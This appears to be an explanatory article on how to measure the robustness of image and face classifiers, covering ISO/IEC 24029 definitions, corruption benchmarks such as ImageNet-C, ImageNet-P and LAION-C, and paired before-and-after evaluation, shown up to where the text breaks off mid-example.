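# Measuring how robustly neural networks classify faces, objects and scenes

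## What it means for a classifier to be robust

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture, choosing from a fixed list of classes such as "dog", "car" or "airplane". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training on many labelled pictures. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on pictures held back from training. Lohn (2020) pointed out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that those pictures almost always come from the same collection as the training pictures, while the pictures a network classifies in use often differ from both.

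Robustness is how well a network's answers hold up when its inputs vary in a stated way, for instance through fog, a cheaper camera or deliberate tampering. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), part 1 of the 24029 series from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, calls a system robust if it can keep performing as well as before "under any circumstances", which no test could establish. The same document warns that even a goal such as robustness to inputs unlike the training data is too vague, because a network may meet it fully or not at all depending on the inputs. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) uses the more workable phrase "under specified changes in its input data".

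### From pixels to an answer

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. In Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC (2023) describes a classifier as a mathematical function that takes these numbers, computes a probability for every class and returns the class with the highest one. The network's last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

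$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the scores for dog, cat and horse are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the label is "dog", and the network's confidence is 0.67. If noise in the picture changes the scores to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10, and the label changes to "cat". A test that records only labels would miss any change in the scores that left "dog" with the highest one.

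Face recognition cannot work from a fixed list of classes, because most of the people it has to tell apart were not in the training data. Its network instead turns each face into a list of numbers, an embedding, typically a few hundred long. Training pushes the lists for two photographs of one person together and the lists for different people apart. To compare two faces with lists $a$ and $b$, the system computes a similarity, often the cosine of the angle between them:

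$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A face recognition system reports a match if the similarity between two face images exceeds a threshold. In verification (1:1), the system checks whether two images show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification (1:N), it searches a gallery of N enrolled faces for a match to one image, the probe.

When a system compares faces, its robustness also depends on the threshold for accepting a match. Suppose two photographs of one woman have a similarity of 0.62 and the threshold is 0.50. If blur in one photograph lowers the similarity to 0.45, the system rejects her. With a threshold of 0.40 it would have accepted her, but it would also have accepted more strangers. Face recognition tests therefore count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately and state the threshold.

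### Correct, still correct, or only unchanged

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, $x'$ is an altered version of the picture and $f$ is the network. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures with $f(x)=y$. Accuracy on varied inputs is the share of altered pictures with $f(x')=y$. Consistency is the share of altered pictures with $f(x')=f(x)$, whether or not the answer is right. ISO/IEC calls consistency "stability".

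A classifier can be perfectly consistent and still be inaccurate. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small pictures, has ten equally common classes, one of which is dogs. A network that answers "dog" to everything has a clean accuracy of 10% on it, an accuracy of 10% under any blur or noise, and a consistency of 100%. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), which concerns classifiers built from decision trees, includes correctness in its definition of robustness: a classifier is stable on an input if no permitted manipulation changes its answer, and robust if it is both stable and correct. Robustness in that sense can never exceed accuracy on the same test set, as *Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes, and the same reasoning applies to neural networks. Accuracy on altered pictures can exceed clean accuracy, however, because a network may classify the altered version of a picture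 correctly after getting the original wrong.

The useless network also does well on a common alternative measure, the drop in performance. In a draft of Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC (2025) proposes measuring a system under normal and abnormal conditions and considering it robust if the difference stays below a threshold fixed beforehand. The network that always answers "dog" has a drop of zero. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for software that forecasts the paths of moving agents, identifies the same problem with weak predictors, which degrade little because they already perform poorly. It reports two scores, one against a naive baseline and one against the same predictor without the shift. For a classifier, reporting clean accuracy next to the drop mostly solves this problem.

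### Which inputs, how far, and who is right

An evaluator of robustness has to choose what to vary. A perturbation is any change to an input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Perturbations that imitate ordinary damage, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, are called corruptions, and test collections exist for them. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. The evaluator can also collect different pictures instead of altering existing ones. This tests how well the network handles distribution shift, which is a difference between the kind of data it was trained or first tested on and the kind it is now given.

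A shift can occur without any unusual inputs. In a speech recognition example from the draft of Part 3, developers assume equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80% of the actual users are male. If the system is right for 95% of men and 85% of women (invented figures), its overall accuracy is 90% on the expected mix, 93% when 80% of speakers are men, and 87% when 80% are women, even though the system and the individual recordings haven't changed.

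The evaluator must also specify how much the inputs may change. For changes to pixels, the limit is usually a distance: the largest change to any one pixel value ($L_\infty$), the square root of the summed squared changes ($L_2$), or the number of pixels that differ ($L_0$). A network's robustness can depend on which distance is used. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which networks defended against $L_\infty$ changes were easier to fool with $L_0$ changes than undefended networks were. Pixel distances are also poorly suited to some changes. Rotating a photograph by five degrees alters nearly every pixel but doesn't change what people think it shows, so tests of rotation specify the angle instead.

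Measuring robustness also requires deciding what the correct answer is once the picture has changed. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes three conventions. Suppose a network correctly reads a handwritten 3, and someone gradually closes its loops until people read it as an 8. If the network now answers "8", it is wrong under the "corrupted-instance" convention, which keeps the original label, and under "prediction-change", which compares the new answer with the network's earlier one. It is right under "error-region", which compares the answer with the true class of the altered image. When the change is slight, the original label and the true class of the altered image are the same. Prediction-change is the easiest to apply because nobody has to label anything, but it is also the only one of the three that a network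 can pass by giving every image the same answer.

Some pictures have no certain label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. Even an ideal classifier gets some of these pictures wrong. Requiring it to give the same correct answer throughout a neighbourhood of every picture adds more errors where the neighbourhoods of two classes overlap. Zhang and Sun calculated that no classifier could have a provably robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10; the best existing method in 2023 reached 62.84%. This limit depends on how well they estimated the underlying distribution of pictures, which nobody knows exactly, but it suggests that some of a network's errors may be unavoidable.

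### Average, worst group and worst case

The remaining question is how to combine many answers into one score. In the invented table below, two networks classify ten altered versions of each of four photographs. Each photograph's cells show how many of the ten versions each network classified correctly.

| Network | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Average accuracy | Photos with all ten right | Accuracy on worst photo |
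|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 95% | 2 of 4 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 85% | 3 of 4 | 40% |

A is better on average. A worst-case score counts a photograph as correct only if the classifier makes no errors on any altered version of it, and by that score B is better, 75% to 50%. A worst-group score is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. If photo 4 represents all photographs taken at night, A is better by that score. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise that tolerates errors on a small proportion of the changes. If one error in ten is allowed, A scores 100% and B still scores 75%.

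Each of these measures has a different use, and none is the true robustness of A or B. The average suits random damage, and the worst case suits an opponent who can try all ten versions and submit one that fools the network. Scoring each group separately reveals failures that an average can obscure. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) found that a network that sorts small pictures of clothing was much less robust on pullovers than on sandals.

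The ranking of real networks can also depend on the measure. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one trained on adversarial examples. The ordinary network had the higher clean accuracy, at 94.85% to 83.83%. Against AutoAttack, a set of programs that search for a damaging change, the ordinary network got 0% right and the adversarially trained network 46.34%. Under random noise of at most 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the adversarially trained network also had the higher average score, at 99.63% to 97.64%.

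The noise scores cover only the pictures that each network classified correctly when clean. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that a network gets no credit for repeating a wrong answer after noise is added, but it also means that the two networks are scored on slightly different sets of pictures. Multiplying each score by the network's clean accuracy counts pictures it got wrong from the start as failures. This gives 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the other, which reverses their order. With noise of up to 0.12, the same calculation gives 44.6% and 79.5%, so the other network leads again. Which network scores higher here depends on both the size of the change and which pictures are counted.

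A worst-case score also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for inputs that cause errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared two protocols for attacking a large set of image classifiers. Switching to AutoAttack cut the mean adversarial score from 0.2 to 0.04, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean they ranked the classifiers identically.

### Near one picture and over all pictures

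Local robustness concerns the surroundings of a single input. Part 2 gives the example of a photograph correctly classified as a car: the local property might be that every rotation of it by up to five degrees also comes out as "car". In the form that Wang and colleagues quote, a network is locally robust at $x$ within a distance $\delta$ if, for every $x'$,

$$\|x - x'\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

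As written this is consistency. Zhang and Sun's version requires $f(x')=y$, which brings correctness back in.

Researchers often want to find the largest $\delta$ for which the property holds. An attack that finds an error at distance 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.05, and a mathematical proof that no error exists within 0.02 gives a lower bound of 0.02. Wang and colleagues' formula for the upper bound implies that every change beyond it fools the network. This is too strong, because many larger changes may be harmless even if one change at 0.05 causes an error.

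Global robustness is meant to cover all inputs, but it can't be defined as local robustness at every input, because no network that gives more than one answer over the whole space of possible pictures can meet that definition. If we blend a photograph of a dog into one of a cat in tiny steps, the label must switch at some step, and the pictures just before and after the switch are nearly identical but have different labels. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) shows more generally that a classifier with two possible answers can be stable at every point only if the space of inputs falls into disconnected pieces. The space of real photographs might be disconnected in this way, since the half-blended animals are not photographs of anything. But nobody has a rule for deciding which grids of pixels are photographs, and Part 2 notes that global properties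 are easier to specify where each input has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance.

Researchers have avoided this problem in several ways, and Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no agreed definition of robustness. One proposal lets the network decline to answer in a strip at least $\delta$ wide between classes, so that no two pictures within $\delta$ of each other get conflicting labels. Another limits how much the output may change instead of forbidding a change of label. The rest are statistics computed over a test set: the average distance to the nearest error, the share of pictures with an error within $\delta$, or accuracy on a benchmark of altered pictures.

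Most published figures are summaries of this last sort, and they describe a population of pictures only as well as the sample represents it. For 90% accuracy on 10,000 independently drawn pictures, the margin of sampling error is about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. That margin covers only the random variation in drawing pictures from one source, so it doesn't apply to accuracy on pictures from another.

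### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 divides methods of assessing robustness into three types. Statistical methods run the network on specified datasets and check whether a measure reaches a target. Part 1 gives the example of counting how many defective units a system produces. Formal methods try to prove mathematically that a property holds over a whole domain, for example that a system always stays within its safety bounds. They end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Empirical methods rely on field trials, observation and expert judgement of whether behaviour is satisfactory, so another team may not be able to reproduce the result.

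Part 1 recommends combining formal and statistical methods, since each covers only part of the question. Tests are unlikely to include enough variety to guarantee anything, and proofs usually need approximations because there are so many pixels and weights. Roughly, formal methods suit worst-case claims about small changes to one picture, and statistical methods suit claims about averages over many pictures. Adversarial attacks fall in between, because they are tests that search for the worst case but don't prove that they have found it.

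ISO/IEC has not revised Part 1 since publishing it in March 2021. Its catalogue still listed that first edition in July 2026, and Standards New Zealand's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reproduces the text unchanged. ISO/IEC published Part 2, on formal methods, in August 2023. It sent national bodies a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, dated December 2025, and the vote on that draft had closed by 28 April 2026. ISO/IEC still listed Part 3 as under development in June 2026, so its rules may change, including the one that evaluators must fix and justify their thresholds before they test.

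## Blur, noise and weather added to photographs of objects

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and developers have long compared object classifiers by their error rate on its 50,000 validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged those images in ordinary ways and ran the same comparison again. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption, all produced by computer programs:

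- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of damage comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph and 3.75 million test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the damage within each severity level where they could, so no two photographs have the same fog cloud.

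The benchmark is meant to test how well a network classifies images with kinds of damage that were absent from its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. They allow training on any other images, with the usual cropping and mirroring, and supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

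### How the scores are calculated

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Each network's error rate on a corruption is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 resulting ratios. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower scores are better.

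An mCE measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's, though it is easy to mistake for an error rate. ResNet-50, a standard network of the late 2010s, has an mCE of 76.7%. Multiplying each of its 15 corruption errors by AlexNet's error for that type and averaging the results gives its actual error rate on the damaged images, about 61%. Its error rate on clean images is 23.9%.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it is good at classifying photographs in general. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's clean error first:

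$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

(The original formula lacks the inner brackets, but only subtracting the clean error at every severity reproduces the published scores.) The relative mCE is the average over the 15 types.

Suppose a network misclassifies 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of images at the five severities of fog, and AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The network's corruption error is 200/350, or 57%. If the network misclassifies 10% of clean images and AlexNet 40%, fog raises both error rates by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percentage points. The network's relative score is then 150/150, or 100%, even though it is more accurate than AlexNet at every severity.

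However, the relative score can get worse when a network improves. If the same network's clean error fell from 10% to 5% and its error in fog stayed the same, its relative score would rise from 100% to 117%. As with other measures of the drop in performance, a network that always gives the same answer would also get a perfect score, here 0, although its ordinary mCE would be about 129%.

The benchmark's weighting is also questionable. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions in proportion to how often they occur in the world, but the benchmark counts all 15 types equally, even though they are not equally common. Dividing by AlexNet's error changes the weighting further, so that one percentage point gained on brightness lowers the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one gained on Gaussian noise. Some types may also be near duplicates. Laugros, Caplier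 and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, say that two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to them is correlated, and that no objective criterion exists for whether a benchmark covers a wide range of independent corruptions. Gaussian and shot noise are close to one test counted twice, since their corruption errors in the 2019 results never differ by more than two points for any of the seven networks in the main table.

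### Flips between nearly identical images

ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark, measures consistency. It turns each validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which the picture changes very slightly from one frame to the next: it slides sideways by one pixel, say, or brightens a little. There are ten kinds of change. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the network's answers differ:

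$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x^{(i)}_j) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right]$$

If a network labels five frames dog, dog, cat, dog, dog, its answer changes at two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 50%. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous one, because each noisy frame is made directly from the clean photograph. The same five answers would then give one flip in four, or 25%. A network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's is its flip rate, and the average over the ten kinds of alteration is the mean flip rate, or mFR.

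Hendrycks and Dietterich tested ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on sequences of 31 frames in which a photograph gradually changed in size. The network's predicted label changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times per sequence, even though the frames look almost the same to a person.

The flip rate measures only consistency, so it can't distinguish between three of the five possible outcomes when each image is compared with its altered version: a correct answer becomes wrong, a wrong answer becomes correct, or one wrong answer changes to another.

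In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large networks from OpenAI and Meta that output embeddings instead of labels. They used nine kinds of everyday editing, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. The embeddings were generally not robust. The edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them, and Liu and colleagues could predict the size of the loss from their robustness scores.

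### Results since 2019

The table gives the results that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for some networks of the time. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
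| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that these networks had become more accurate in general but hardly any better at withstanding image damage itself. But DenseNet-161, which is only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, has a relative mCE 20 points lower, so something about its design or size did help. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better flip rate.

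Many recent tests take a large network already trained on a great many images, leave it unchanged, and train only a simple classifier on its embeddings. *DINOv2* (2023) reports an ImageNet-C score of 45.3 for OpenCLIP ViT-G/14, which was trained on two billion captioned web images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports 31.4 for a large version of DINOv2 and 29.9 for Proteus, a network of the same size trained to imitate DINOv2 using only ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. If these are mCE values, as is usual for this benchmark, Proteus gets roughly a quarter of the damaged images wrong, compared with 61% for ResNet-50. The small version of DINOv2 scores 54.3, so size matters a good deal. The successor network in *DINOv3* (2025) had the best ImageNet-C result of the unchanged networks in that paper's comparison.

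mCE scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same baseline network and the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed any network to serve as the baseline, and one that makes fewer errors than AlexNet raises every other network's score.

For now, evaluators have to test networks on damaged images, because they cannot reliably predict robustness from the training data alone. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) attempted such predictions for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, the small-picture versions of the two benchmarks. They trained many networks of three designs and calculated a wide range of quantities that might predict how well each would perform on damaged pictures. Quantities that predicted performance on clean test pictures did not reliably predict it on damaged ones, and the best predictors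 varied with the design.

### Corruptions unlike those used in training

The most common way to improve a score on ImageNet-C is data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness. Developers follow the benchmark's rules by leaving out the 15 test corruptions, but the alterations they use can still resemble them.

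Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) ran a small experiment on CIFAR-10 in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained networks on pictures made by overlaying several altered copies of the original. Each network was trained on one type of alteration, and none on motion blur. When tested on motion blur, the networks trained on shifted or otherwise geometrically altered copies did much better than an ordinary network, but those trained on altered colours did not. This is probably because several overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

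To see how general the pattern was, Mintun and colleagues used a trained network's internal features to measure the distance between an augmentation method and a corruption. They measured from the single augmented example closest to the corruption's average effect, because a network can learn from a few similar examples even when most of its training images are different. Across 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, a smaller distance went with a lower error for most corruptions. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but poor for brightness.

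They then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, by making 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten least like the originals. These include checkerboards, sparkles and patterns of concentric waves. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would make about as many errors on the new benchmark as on the old one. The errors below are plain percentages, not scaled by AlexNet's errors, and the gains are the differences from ordinary training.

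| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds square patches of noise to the training images, loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix, which mixes many different alterations, keeps more than half. The two perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, so their scores on that original benchmark don't predict this difference.

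To check whether the new corruptions were just harder for good networks, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation, such as a different design or more training data. Three did better on the new corruptions and two did slightly worse, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. These results make resemblance between training and test images a more plausible explanation than greater difficulty.

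However, results on the new benchmark also depend heavily on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Ten or 15 corruptions is a small sample of everything that can happen to a photograph, and Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping some dissimilar types hidden until the final test. They think the four extra types supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose.

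These numbers may not be directly comparable with results from the downloadable ImageNet-C images. Those images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so one with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. Mintun and colleagues avoided this compression by applying the corruptions in memory, and they warn that the difference can change results, especially for fine-grained noise.

### Corruptions already on the web

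Training sets of billions of web images probably include most of the kinds of damage that ImageNet-C tests, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025, *LAION-C*) easily found such pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train many networks. They argue that a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a network can handle unfamiliar damage.

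Their replacement, also called LAION-C, uses six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small photographs, and another redraws it in short, bent vertical lines. The other four shift strips of the image sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other photographs ("stickers"), or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard. Each distortion has five intensities. The test has 131,040 images in only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take it too.

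Li and colleagues measured how unfamiliar these distortions are by comparing the statistics of image collections' features inside a trained network. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also count the networks' lower accuracy as evidence of unfamiliarity, but this is weaker evidence because a distortion can also lower accuracy by hiding most of the picture. To check that the images could still be classified, they trained one network on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the images still contained a lot of usable information.

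The best network, a very large model from the EVA family, got 67.5% right. A ResNet-50 got 19.9%, and guessing would give about 6%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, got 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images. Nineteen students took the test in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. They averaged 47.0%, and the best student got 55.2%.

Prior exposure to similar distortions doesn't fully explain the best networks' success on ImageNet-C, because they also handle distortions they have probably never encountered, and do so better than people do on average. Their lead comes largely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. The best human result beat every listed network on mosaics and, narrowly, on shifted strips. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks do well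 there by using what remains of the background. That is a real ability, but not the one the term "object recognition" suggests.

A large BEiT v2 network trained only on ImageNet images scored 47.7%, while a smaller network first trained on LAION, a dataset of web images, scored 36.4%, so exposure to the web doesn't determine the ranking either. Among 40 networks that got at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means that roughly one pair of networks in six changes order from one benchmark to the other. ImageNet-C scores still help show which network is more robust, though less than the benchmark's long use might suggest.

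### Confidence as well as answers

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, occasionally become more accurate when an image gets worse. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built Bench-C to find out what causes such changes. It has 849 multiple-choice questions about images. The images are corrupted in 19 ways at five severities, while the questions and answer options stay the same.

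Bench-C looks at the probability a model gives to each option. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen answer and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the spread of probability over the options, from 0 (all on one) to 1 (equal on all). With $\Delta$ for the change from the clean to the corrupted image, and $[z]_+$ for $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the Robustness Alignment Score is

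$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta\mathcal{C} - [\Delta\mathcal{C}]_+[-\Delta\mathcal{S}]_+ - [\Delta\mathcal{S}]_+[-\Delta\mathcal{C}]_+$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer with 90% confidence on the clean image and with 50% confidence on a blurred one. Accuracy and consistency don't reflect this drop, but the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so the score is −0.4. If the model instead gave a wrong answer 90% confidence on the blurred image, the gap would grow to 0.9 and the score would be −0.8. The two extra terms lower the score when a model becomes worse but more decisive, or better but less decisive.

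Sui and colleagues tested 13 models. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, each model lost between 4.0 and 11.5 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, the largest loss and the worst RAS. Falcon2 lost the least accuracy, but mPLUG-Owl3 had the best RAS, so which model looks most robust again depends on the score used.

Across the pooled models, 12.0% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4.8% changed from wrong to right. The net loss was 7.2 points, although nearly 17% of answers changed between right and wrong. As the damage got more severe, the score improved on questions the models had first got wrong and worsened, by more, on those they had first got right. Sui and colleagues interpret the improvement as instability, which seems right, because a model that changes a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the correct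 option by chance.

These percentages don't describe ordinary use. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept ones on which three small models' answers varied with severity, because questions whose answers never change don't help distinguish between models. The filter also compares the five damaged versions only with one another, not with the clean image. If a corruption changed an answer at the lowest severity and the answer then stayed the same, the corruption would count as having had no effect.

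### What a severity level means

All of these benchmarks number their severities from 1 to 5, so readers may assume that level 3 is a fixed amount of damage. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (May 2026) checked whether it is in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. Their taxonomy sorts damage into 12 groups by where it arises (the surroundings, the lens and sensor, the image processing, or later transmission) and how it looks, such as noise, blur or a colour shift. Blur from a badly focused lens and blur from a phone's smoothing software may look alike, but they vary across the image in different ways, and robustness to one doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

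To compare the strengths of corruptions, Becker and colleagues measured how much each corrupted image differs from its original. One of their measures, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. At level 3 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, LPIPS averages 0.51 for Gaussian noise and 0.23 for pixelation. Elastic stretching doesn't get steadily stronger from level 1 to level 5. Its LPIPS values are 0.42, 0.51, 0.21, 0.33 and 0.40, and two other measures also put level 3 below level 1. These values come from COCO, a different collection of photographs, and might differ somewhat on ImageNet.

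The mismatch in severity levels is larger between benchmarks. Becker and colleagues combined 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C with 24 from research on perceived image quality and 16 that imitate camera and system failures. They tested an object detector, a network that locates objects as well as naming them, on all of these. Corruptions labelled level 3 could have a barely measurable effect in one set and a severe effect in another. Even "Gaussian blur" meant different amounts of blur in the first two sets. At the same level, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally harmed detection more than the image-quality ones, which fits their purpose as stress tests.

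The corruption error adds up all five severity levels, so it does not change if the levels are in the wrong order. A wrong order does invalidate a claim that a network is robust "up to level 3", as well as a comparison of two kinds of damage at the same level. Measured distances help with both problems, but Becker and colleagues caution that they describe the strength of the damage and not the difficulty of the task. A small change can remove the one detail that identifies an object, while a large change in brightness may leave the object easy to recognise.

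## Comparing each image with its altered version

An evaluator who compares accuracy before and after damage learns how many images a network got right each time, but not whether they were the same images. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out what an evaluator gains by pairing the two answers for each image. Each image then has one of five outcomes. The percentages in the table are invented.

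| Outcome | Clean image | Altered image | Share | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | $h$ | 10% | 20% |
| Correction | wrong | right | $r$ | 0% | 10% |
| Persistent error | wrong | same wrong answer | $s$ | 0% | 10% |
| Changed error | wrong | different wrong answer | $w$ | 20% | 0% |
| Retained correctness | right | right | $k$ | 70% | 60% |

Clean accuracy $a_0$ is the share of harmful flips plus retained correctness, and accuracy on the altered images $a_1$ is the share of corrections plus retained correctness. Subtracting one from the other removes $k$:

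$$a_0 - a_1 = (h + k) - (r + k) = h - r$$

The fall in accuracy therefore equals harmful flips minus corrections. Both networks fall from 80% to 70%, but Network 2 misclassifies twice as many images that it had classified correctly before alteration. Harmful flips could reach 30% with the same two accuracies, because out of 100 images, the 80 classified correctly before alteration and the 70 classified correctly afterward may have only 50 in common.

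Publishing consistency as well would not distinguish these two networks, because the label-change rate (one minus consistency) is $h + r + w$, which is 30% for both. One more number, such as $k$, would determine all five shares.

How much the flips cancel out depends on the test. Corrections can't exceed the share of images that the network originally got wrong, so they matter most when the questions are hard and the damage is slight. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini counted flips for vision-language models in *VLM-RobustBench* (2026). On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions about images, mild damage caused 2.16% harmful flips and 1.74% corrections, so the accuracy score didn't reflect most of the harm. On the easier MMBench, strong damage caused 6.33% harmful flips and 1.78% corrections. Accuracy rises if corrections outnumber harmful flips, as Sui and colleagues observed under some mild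 corruptions.

### Right answers that are no longer accepted

Many systems use a network's answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise give no answer. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that such a threshold doesn't catch errors made with high confidence. Damage to an image can also affect these systems in ways that the five outcomes don't capture, because the network's answer may stay correct while its confidence drops below the threshold.

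Wei and colleagues illustrate this with two images of one class and a threshold of 0.8. Call the class "dog" and the only alternative "cat". The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on one clean image and 0.6 on the other. On the altered images the probabilities of "dog" are 0.6 and 0.2, so the network now gives one of them the answer "cat" with 0.8 confidence. If nobody recorded which altered image came from which original, there are two possibilities:

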